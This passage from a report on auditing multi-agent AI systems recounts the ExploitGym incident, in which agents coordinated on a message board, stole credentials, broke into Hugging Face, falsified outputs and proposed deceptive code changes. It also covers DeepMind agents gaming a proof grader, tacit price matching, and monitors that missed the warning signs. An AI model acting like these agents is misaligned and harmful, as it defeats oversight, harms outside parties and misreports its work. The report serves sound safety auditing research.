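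A permission field also has no effect where the software doesn't check it. MemClaw let an agent with low access rights fetch another team's entry by its identifier, because lookups by identifier checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The operator fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test MemClaw refused all 36 such requests.

An auditor also needs to know who used an entry. The d field traces the shortened note back to March, but connecting the note to the orders of agents B and C requires a log of reads and resulting actions. Ding and colleagues argue that without such records an auditor can inspect a memory's current contents but cannot reconstruct why an agent acted. They found little work on the problem. Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, while 88 deal with auditing it and 27 with rollback, which means undoing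 the decisions that a bad entry caused. A work can count in several categories, and the survey does not cover all the literature. However, its searches targeted governance and rollback, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from a failure to search for such work.

### Is a store enough by itself?

A group may be unable to use the information it has stored. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) examined this with simulated agents that searched a grid for food. The agents contained no language model, and each scored the neighbouring cells with a fixed formula and moved to the best one. They could keep private lists of where they had found food or danger, and they could leave markers on the grid for others. The lists and the markers both faded over time.

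Khushiyant switched private memory and markers on and off separately. With seven agents on a grid of 15 by 15 cells, the average scores over 50 runs were:

| | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---|---|
| With private memory | 1,654 | 1,564 |
| Without private memory | 910 | 927 |

Private memory alone raised the score by 68.7% over having neither memory nor markers. The score comes almost entirely from the food collected per agent, which rose from 62 to 104. Markers alone made no statistically detectable difference. Adding markers to private memory raised the score by another 90 points, but runs varied so much that the standard error of this difference is about 66, so it could easily be due to chance.

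Khushiyant concludes that agents need private memory to interpret environmental traces. The design makes this result likely, because markers act partly by strengthening entries in an agent's own memory, and an agent without memory has no entries to strengthen. Khushiyant also suggests that outdated markers misled the agents without memory, since the marker-only group did worse than agents that moved at random, which scored 1,117. But the agents with neither memory nor markers also did worse than random movement, and they had no markers to mislead them.

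The markers did change the group's behavior. Marker-only agents visited 90.1% of the grid, compared with 85.4% for agents with neither. A store can therefore influence a group without improving its performance, and an auditor who looks only at performance would miss this.

Crowding also changes the results. With 500 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, marker-only agents scored 105 on a combined measure, compared with 75 for agents with both markers and memory. These scores are on a different scale from those above. The marker-only agents still collected less food, 24.8 units each compared with 28.7.

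The study shows that only a reader that can interpret a store can use the state it holds, but it does not show that language-model agents need private memory to do so. They learned to read in training, and agent C understood the Lindner entry on its first day. The grid result would be a closer parallel if the entry were "Lindner: use procedure 4" and only the agents' private notes explained procedure 4.

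### The wipe-and-keep test

An auditor can find out which of these situations applies by copying the deployment and removing parts of it. Suppose the auditor makes four copies of the purchasing group. One keeps both the private memories and the shared store, one loses the store, one loses the private memories, and one loses both. Each copy receives 100 purchases from Lindner worth more than 2,000 euros, and the auditor counts how many the agents split. The invented results below show four patterns, one per column:

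| Private memories | Shared store | Carried in the store | Carried in private memories | Full copy in each | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 81 | 80 | 82 | 80 |
| Keep | Wipe | 4 | 78 | 79 | 6 |
| Wipe | Keep | 79 | 6 | 80 | 5 |
| Wipe | Wipe | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If the store holds the practice, wiping the store stops the splitting, whatever happens to the private memories. If the private memories hold it, only wiping those stops the splitting. If each holds a full copy, splitting continues until the auditor wipes both. The last column fits the "procedure 4" case, in which the store names the procedure and the private notes explain it, so wiping either one stops the splitting.

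A single number separates these patterns. Let N₁₁ be the count with both kept, N₁₀ with only the private memories, N₀₁ with only the store, and N₀₀ with neither. The interaction is

(N₁₁ − N₁₀) − (N₀₁ − N₀₀),

which is the effect of the store when private memories are present minus its effect when they are absent. It is 3 and 1 in the columns where one place carries the practice, −73 where each has a full copy, and 74 where both are needed. A large positive value resembles synergy and a large negative one resembles redundancy, although the test measures the effects of removing things and not mutual information. In Khushiyant's results the interaction is 107 points, about 1.3 standard errors from zero, while private memory alone adds 637. They fit the pattern in which private memory carries the behaviour.

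The auditor needs all four runs. If the auditor wiped only the store, the "full copy in each" group would keep splitting orders, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the store played no part. In the "both needed" group, the same wipe would end the practice, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the store alone was responsible. If splitting continues in all four copies, its cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the model's weights, the agents' instructions or Lindner's own order form.

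The wipe has to be complete. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting an entry may leave its content in summaries, search indexes and cached prompts, and an agent that has already read the entry also has it in its context window. Asking the agents whether they remember the entry is not a sufficient check. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose memory several users share, tests deletion by trying to extract the deleted information from later answers, and does not cover what remains in the underlying stores.

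Wiping can also disrupt the agents' behavior more broadly. A drop in split orders might only mean that the agents have stopped ordering, so the auditor should count ordinary purchases too. Replacing entries with unrelated text of similar length, as Liu and Zhao did with their passages, causes less disruption than leaving the store empty. Each purchase should start from the same saved copy, because agents might otherwise relearn the practice from earlier invoices.

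If the results point to the store, the auditor still has to find the entry responsible. Deleting entries one at a time would fail in the Lindner case because agent C could follow either the shortened note or agent B's later one. With provenance links, the auditor can see that both notes derive from the order in March and remove the two together.

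## Communication between agents in two large groups

The Lindner entry had no effect until a buyer searched the store and found it. Agents that can write to one another pass on findings much faster, and hundreds of them may act on a finding before anybody checks it.

Suppose agent D misreads Lindner's website and tells the other three buyers that prices will rise on Friday. All three place large orders on Thursday. An auditor who examines one of them finds the order and the message that made ordering early reasonable. The misreading appears only in agent D's record, which contains no large order. To learn that one mistake caused three orders, the auditor has to read all four records together. If a buyer's harness has since dropped the message to shorten the context, that buyer's record contains an order with no visible reason.

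When one agent sends a conclusion to another over a channel, the second agent uses it as a premise without having the evidence for it. Records from two large groups of agents in the summer of 2026 are detailed enough to trace this.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But many of them began to exchange messages through a server from which they all installed software, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

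Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the events of 7 to 13 July for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. The board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

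The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and the transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning that the models write out before they act. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them to follow a finding from one transcript to the next. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

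They also tested how complete the transcripts were. For a random sample of 100 messages, they searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts have gaps, they could read a little over 90% of the board's activity.

On their first two visits to OpenAI, they had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, they wrongly concluded that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a phase of some joint project. On the third visit, with the larger collection, they learned that it was an agent's name.

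### What one transcript contained

A single transcript was often enough to show that an agent had broken the rules. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An auditor who judged that agent on its transcript alone would have failed it, unlike in the purchasing case, where every agent passed.

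It was harder to see where an agent's premises came from. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 founded the board. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the founder sent it a file of notes. The successor wrote in its reasoning that it did not need to check a certain piece of source code because, according to the notes, another agent had already inspected it. The successor's transcript includes the conclusion of that inspection without the inspection itself.

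The founder also passed on a mistaken belief about scoring. By then, agents on the board could work out the flag for any task without using the flaw. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, and the founder told its successor that the scorer was strict about this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, the successor sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at making cheating look legitimate. An auditor with every transcript and message could not have determined whether the belief was true, because that depended on how OpenAI had set up the evaluation.

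Agents that received assignments often split them up and passed parts on. A transcript might then show which agent had handed over the work, but not which agent had originated it. When the investigators traced assignments for 30 randomly chosen agents, they found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even the low end of that range is above the share of assignments the successor gave directly, which the investigators put at roughly 10% while it was active.

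The attack on Hugging Face also began earlier than most participants' transcripts would show. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset there and asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found some and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent obtained data from a Hugging Face server, and another agent repeated this and posted instructions. A third, MARB051, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the work. Hundreds of agents joined within hours. An agent that joined at noon might have had the alert and the instructions in its context, but not the question that had started the search two days before.

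One link in this chain is uncertain even in the combined record. The investigators think 38148c was following an assignment from MARB051, but their only evidence is that 38148c wrote in its reasoning that it should report to MARB051.

The founder's transcript is wrong about the founder's role. When other agents began to post, the founder concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its first message had prompted many of them. An auditor who relied on that transcript, or who asked the founder, would have wrongly concluded that the group formed spontaneously. The order of the messages on the board and the transcripts of the agents that read them show the founder's influence.

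Some agents never learned the results of their own experiments because they arranged for automatic reports about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. Such an agent's transcript includes the experiment but not its result, which may appear in later agents' transcripts with no record of how it was produced.

The messages were also hard for people to read. Many were strings of abbreviations, yet agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared unspoken context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The messages resemble the "procedure 4" entry, except that the background needed to read them may have been in the agents' weights and task instructions.

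### Gaps in the combined record

The investigators did not have all the messages. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on that server, and some agents also exchanged files through outside services. Some agents had gained administrator rights over the server's cluster by 19 July, so they may have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues consider significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out.

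The transcripts have a similar weakness. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contain outputs that the agents falsified. The falsifications that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators would probably have missed more convincing ones.

The transcripts were also difficult to analyze because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the agents in the attack also used.

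The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first report might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The second agent treated approval from fellow attackers as a sign of permission. An auditor, human or AI, can make this mistake whenever a transcript shows that permission was given but not whether the giver had the authority to give it.

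OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. They could trace how information passed between agents, but could not rerun the group without the board to see what it would have done.

### A cheat that spread through a proof library

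Google DeepMind's researchers did control their group. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues, describes 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and working together on 71 mathematical problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, give the study's design and main figures.

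The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every proof that passed the grader. All agents had the same weights and core instructions but different mathematical personas. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

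After 57 minutes, the group had solved 37 problems honestly. An agent called prover-theta then discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing the text that the grader compared. The grader accepted the result, and the platform added it to the library. Other agents searching the library for useful techniques worked out the trick from the accepted files and copied it into their notes. Later, agents also shared it in messages. The remaining 34 problems were recorded as solved within 27 minutes of the 37th honest solution.

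Besides spreading a technique, an accepted file in the library gave the agents that read it evidence that the grader did not enforce the rule. According to the technology site tbreak, an agent called prover-mu at first took the threatened penalty seriously. After seeing other agents' fake proofs go through, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff." Prover-mu's own record contains the rule, the change of mind and the cheating, but explaining where the fake proofs came from requires prover-theta's record.

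Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, five used it after first refusing, and 24 objected. The remaining 62, the most interesting group for an audit, never noticed it. They kept working on honest proofs, but the platform closed each problem after the first accepted submission, and the open problems ran out. An auditor would rightly pass all 62 but could not tell from their records why they stopped making progress, because the explanation was in library files they had not opened.

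The objectors used the same channels as the cheats. Prover-beta examined the library, realised that the proofs were fake and sent direct messages to three other agents. It also filed complaints and announced in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho privately confirmed that the trick worked but did not submit the result. It posted a public warning, reported the fault and left the simulation. Several objectors and some of the cheats proposed repairs to the grader.

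None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run. They also could not remove a fake proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Prover-rho's warning named the type of trick, so other agents could have learned the method from it, though Prover-rho said that no problems were left.

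The numbers come from one run, but tbreak reports that agents divided into cheats, converts and objectors again in independent runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Other models, or agents given other instructions, may not divide in similar proportions.

### Who could read the channels

In the DeepMind study, the researchers provided the library and the public board, and any agent could open them. The board in the Hugging Face incident was open to any agent that found it. OpenAI ran the server, so its staff could in principle have read the board too, but they had no routine reason to look for messages there because the company had not set up the server for messaging.

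Warning signs had appeared by 26 June, when one agent's transcript mentioned a bulletin board on the same system. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

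Paglieri and colleagues recommend that developers give groups of agents open channels that people can audit. As Clark quotes them, this allows "both human oversight and decentralized audit by the agents themselves." The study offers some support. Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 objected, which they could do because they could see one another's proofs. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. One wrote that it had no way to report the problem externally.

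This comparison is weak evidence for the effect of the channel, because the models, tasks and instructions all differed. Many of the OpenAI agents had impossible tasks and a shared interest in defeating the scorer. DeepMind's agents competed for problems, so each fake proof took an opportunity away from an honest agent and gave honest agents a reason to object.

The same study also shows a drawback of letting agents communicate. Prover-theta found the trick alone, but the others got it from the library, along with proof that it worked. The Next Web says that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. This is true of prover-theta's own cheating, but learning whether thirteen others would have cheated without the library would take a run in which agents could not see one another's files.

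Forbidding communication is also risky because agents may create channels that nobody is watching. Besides the Hugging Face case, Clark describes an incident in June in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki. They were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The wiki was public, and outside researchers later read the posts, but an auditor would not normally look there.

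On balance, the advice to provide channels is sound if somebody reads them and can act in time. The DeepMind complaints were accurate, and some included a repair, but they had no effect because the researchers read them only after the run. A daily review would also have been too late, since the cheat could finish the problem set in 27 minutes. The library could instead have withheld each accepted proof until it passed a second check. This would have slowed honest collaboration too, but kept other agents from copying the first fake proof. Paglieri and colleagues propose giving agents more power, including ways to settle disputes and penalties that increase with repeated offences. They have not shown that agents would use these powers well, and if most agents in a group wanted to cheat, they could use the powers against those who objected.

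OpenAI plans to rely more on reading agents' reasoning. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists this monitoring among its measures and claims that OpenAI's production safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, since so many agents openly described what they were doing. But a monitor that judges each transcript separately would still not show where a false premise began or how many agents had adopted it. It would also have less evidence if agents used information from a board without mentioning the source.

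### Recorded, but not read together

In both cases the information was held redundantly, unlike the XOR secret, which is absent from every individual agent. The trick with the symbols was in prover-theta's memory, in the notes of the agents that copied it, and in the library, where a careful reader could learn it from one file. The belief in a strict scorer was in the records of a great many OpenAI agents.

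Other facts were spread across the board and the agents' transcripts. No agent needed to know that about 700 others were taking part, but an auditor could count them from these records. The steps from the founder's question to the mass attack were also scattered across them. These facts are group-level state to the extent that they shaped what the group did next. A joint audit recovered much of this information afterwards, but nobody had put it together while the agents were running.

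The investigators followed messages whose content they or their AI readers could recognise as relevant, and did not look for synergy. If two agents had posted two random-looking strings that meant something only in combination, this method could easily have missed them. The incident therefore gives no evidence that agents stored information in that way, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

An auditor who emptied the OpenAI group's message board would have erased what the group knew without removing its tendency to form again. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server with a fresh copy, which by its account erased every message the agents had left. It started new ExploitGym runs on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. The founder of the main board did not know that an earlier one existed. OpenAI changed other things at the same time, so this was not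 a controlled comparison between wiping the board and keeping it, but the quick return suggests that the tendency to build such a board came from the models and their situation. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, and one pointed out that the models' training had included some collaboration with other agents.

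## Conventions, voting rules and division of labour

If every copy of a model tends to build message boards, as OpenAI's agents did, an auditor can find that tendency by testing one copy. But interaction can also give a group a tendency that ordinary tests of its members do not predict.

### How a naming convention forms

The best-studied case is a game in which agents try to pick the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with groups of 24 language-model agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the results of its last five interactions but does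 not mention a wider group. The program shuffles the list every time, so agents can't coordinate by taking the first letter.

All agents in a group ran on the same model, and the experimenters tested four models. Matches were rare at first. Several letters then spread until one took over completely. With three of the models, the whole group used one letter by round 15, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups also reached agreement with 200 agents and with lists of 26 letters, although agents were rewarded only for matching their partner.

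Some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preference explains part of this. When the list was the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred, so an auditor could have predicted the result by asking a fresh agent to pick a letter. But fresh agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no detectable preference among the ten letters in the main experiment, and their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

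### A bias that fresh agents do not show

To find the source of this bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no earlier interactions chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. They chose it 48.7% of the time in their second interaction, again with no detectable bias, and 56.3% of the time in their third.

The agents usually repeated a letter that had just matched and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch, but after some histories they treated the two letters differently. The table pairs each possible memory of two interactions with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. "Q/M" means that the agent chose Q and its partner chose M.

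| Memory | Chance of M next | Mirror image | Chance of M next | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q/M, then M/Q | 0.549 | M/Q, then Q/M | 0.848 | 1.397 |
| Q/M, then M/M | 1.000 | M/Q, then Q/Q | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Q/Q, then Q/M | 0.936 | M/M, then M/Q | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| M/M, then M/M | 0.999 | Q/Q, then Q/Q | 0.011 | 1.010 |

For an agent with no bias, the two chances in each row would add up to 1. Here the sums exceed 1 by a total of 0.506 across the rows. The eight memories are about equally likely, so the average chance of choosing M is (4 + 0.506)/8, or 0.563. Almost four-fifths of the excess comes from the first row, where the agent has had two consecutive failures. The bias then grows because M turns up more often in other agents' choices, so it matches more often, and agents keep a letter that matches.

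Testing a fresh agent can't reveal this bias, because the agent has no memory. But every number in the table describes one agent. An auditor could therefore obtain the numbers and detect the bias by giving a single agent eight prepared histories, without running a group.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, used this fact to simulate much larger groups. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible memory, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. The results agreed closely with runs of the real models. With four models and eleven word pairs, groups sometimes amplified a fresh agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference where a fresh agent was neutral. For example, fresh Llama agents preferred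 "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Fresh agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "his" and "her", but groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and those running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

Group size also affected which word won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 62.6% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. A word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories in a small group, but in a large group such luck averages out and the slight asymmetry in the agents' responses decides the result. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An auditor who tests a small copy of a deployment may therefore see mixed results where the full-sized group would always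 settle on the same word.

For very large groups, an equation replaces the simulation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i,j) be the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i,j).

The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the second counts agents that arrive there. All the chances P_k(i,j) come from tests of one agent, so we can predict the group's behaviour from these tests and the pairing rule. The difficulty is the number of tests, since an agent with two words and a memory of five interactions can have 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories. With ten words the number is 100⁵, or ten billion, and the possible memories of an agent that keeps free-text notes can't be listed this way.

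### Overturning a convention, and when to audit

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. Once the committed agents exceeded a certain share of the group, the whole group switched. This threshold was as low as 2% with Llama 3, which is a single agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama 2. Within each model, it took more committed agents to overturn the letter that the group tended to favour. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

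The findings from an audit of one agent depend on when the audit takes place. Before the first interaction, the agent has no preference to report. While several letters are still competing, its memory may contain two or three of them and does not show which will become the convention. Once the convention exists, the agent's memory contains five matches on the same letter, so the auditor can identify the convention but not how stable it is. The agents in two groups could all have the same memories, yet a single committed agent might be able to overturn the convention in one group, while only a majority could do so in the other.

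### Do the results hold up?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a similar game on twelve small open-weight models, also with 24 agents and ten names. Groups formed conventions with ten of the models. With six of those, the convention was detected after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Five of these six cases have a full record, and in all five the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions.

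The agents had all seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order and ran the game again. The five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name every time. A standard mathematical model of the game, in which agents have no preferences, takes a median of 2,076 interactions. The agents apparently shared a preference for the name itself, as with the letter A, and a test of one fresh agent might have revealed it.

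This confirms that groups form conventions but gives a simpler reason for many of them. It does not refute the Q and M result, because Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list and checked fresh agents for bias. The thresholds are less secure. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models, and it was 20% for two and at least 30% for the other five, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25%. Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. With Phi-3, presenting the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of runs that reached a convention from 90% to zero.

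Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg also objected that models may recognise the game from their training data and act out its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that every model asked thought it was playing against a single opponent. An agent that believed this and kept its first successful letter would hinder the group, because different pairs would keep different letters. The reply also points out that agents following a script would not give in to a committed minority. These are good arguments against a memorised outcome, though the agents may well have learned from their training to repeat a success. For an audit, the origin of this habit matters less than whether testing one agent reveals the habit's effect on a group.

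Groups that mix models are harder to predict. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports games with seven model families in which the stronger model's convention took over, because larger models follow the majority in their memory more firmly. The study leaves open whether this tendency can be measured outside the group, which would make it possible to predict which model will lead.

### Matching prices without an agreement

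Unlike a harmless convention about letters, one about prices could cost customers money. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each aimed to maximise its own profit. In this type of market, known as a Bertrand game, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 euros and four sellers charge 15. If they share 100 customers equally, each earns 125 euros. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 wins every customer and earns 499. The others then have reason to go lower still, until the price is close to 10.

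When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and any participant's messages would have revealed this to an auditor. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed their goods. If every seller in the example follows the rule "match the lowest price on the board", a cut to 14.99 brings no new customers and lowers each seller's profit to 124.75, so no seller has a reason to cut its price. An auditor who reads one agent's record finds an ordinary rule that many shops advertise. The rule's effect on the market depends on whether the other sellers follow it too.

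Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion, but they alone do not prove it, because competition also drives sellers to a common price just above cost. Anthropic does not report the price level or the number of runs for this condition. The agents may also have chosen the same price independently, since copies of a model often make the same choice. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Rerunning the market with the board hidden would show how much of the matching depends on the board.

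Agents that make similar choices can do damage even without coordinating. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and the agents flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending frequent requests is a sensible strategy for an agent that has the system to itself, and it causes congestion only when many agents do it.

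### A verdict that every voter rejects

The agents in a group may also vote, and a program then counts the votes and acts on the result. Philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked on judgement aggregation, the study of how such rules turn individual judgements into a group judgement. Suppose the purchasing company lets three agents decide whether to sign a contract with a new supplier. Its policy is to sign only if the price is fair, the supplier delivers on time and its finances are sound.

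| | Fair price? | On time? | Sound finances? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent applies the policy correctly, and all three conclude that the company should not sign. Yet each of the three premises passes by two votes to one. The company rejects the contract if the program counts votes on the conclusion, but signs it if the program counts votes on each premise and then applies the policy. The program can't follow the majority on all four questions, because the answers in the bottom row contradict the policy.

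An auditor who asks each agent whether to sign hears "no" three times but can't tell from this what the company will do. Three agents that all objected to the price would give the same answers, and the company would then reject the contract under either rule. Reading all of agent A's and B's judgements isn't enough either, because if agent C had rejected the price instead of the finances, the price premise would have failed. The auditor needs all three agents' votes and the counting rule, which may be in a program that none of the agents can see.

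The example shows that a group can act against the unanimous opinion of its members, but not how often this happens. If the agents answered the nine premise questions by tossing coins, there would be 512 equally likely combinations. Under the premise rule, the company would sign in 64 of them, and in 6 of those all three agents would oppose signing. Real agents don't answer at random, and copies of one model will often agree, so the actual frequency could be quite different.

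A group that votes premise by premise can judge each premise more accurately than its members do. If three agents each judge a premise correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3). In *Q&A*, an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), List describes a researcher who marked an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to every exam question. This student did much better than the average real student.

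However, the gain depends on the models making errors independently. If three copies of a model always make the same errors, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* tested groups in which several reports repeated one wrong clue, and found that voting and debate preserved the error. A small model that received only claims checked against the original records beat an unchecked model almost nine times its size by 68 percentage points.

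### Does the group then hold a view of its own?

If the company signs, it acts on a judgement that none of the three agents holds. List argues that some groups are agents in their own right, provided that they represent their environment, have goals, and can act on the environment in pursuit of those goals. A crowd moving through a square does not qualify, even if it has properties that no individual has. The three buyers and their program arguably qualify, because they keep a record of the supplier's merits, aim to find suitable suppliers, and can sign contracts.

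List sees a practical benefit in treating such groups as agents. Sometimes nobody can trace a harm to a particular person's decision, which leaves what he calls a responsibility gap. The law fills this gap for companies by holding the company itself liable. The contract in the example leaves a similar gap, because no agent voted to sign.

A sceptic can reply that the group's view is only a metaphor. The nine votes and the counting rule already predict what the company will do, so attributing a belief to the group explains nothing more. The supposed view would also change from "sign" to "don't sign" if a programmer changed the counting rule, even if every agent's judgement stayed the same. People chose both the rule and the goal, and blaming the group could distract from their responsibility. Punishing the group is also difficult. As List notes, a court can take a company's assets, but it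 is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

The sceptic has the better case in this small example. The claim would be stronger for a group that remembered its earlier verdicts, noticed when a new one contradicted them, and revised one or the other, because a single round of votes would not explain its behaviour as easily. The auditor's work is the same either way, since the votes and the voting rule determine whether the company signs.

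### How constraints get lost between sub-tasks

Voting agents all consider the same question. When agents divide the work instead, each may see only part of the task, and none may see a condition that applies to the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using twelve tasks in which the business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

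Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In one, a bank wanted more profit from lending and noted that its most profitable customers included poor and minority households that often paid late fees. The other two went to a software team, in which a project manager split the work among programmers. One task was to recommend news articles that attract many views without spreading misinformation, and the other was to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at low cost. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

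Language models graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using an ethics rubric based on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured views, misinformation, costs and missed cases of sepsis directly. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
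|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Part of the consultancy gap exists because single agents refused more often and refusals received high ethics scores. Excluding refusals reduced the gap for Opus 4.1 from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, which is still about 1.6 standard deviations. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 in a sample of 74.

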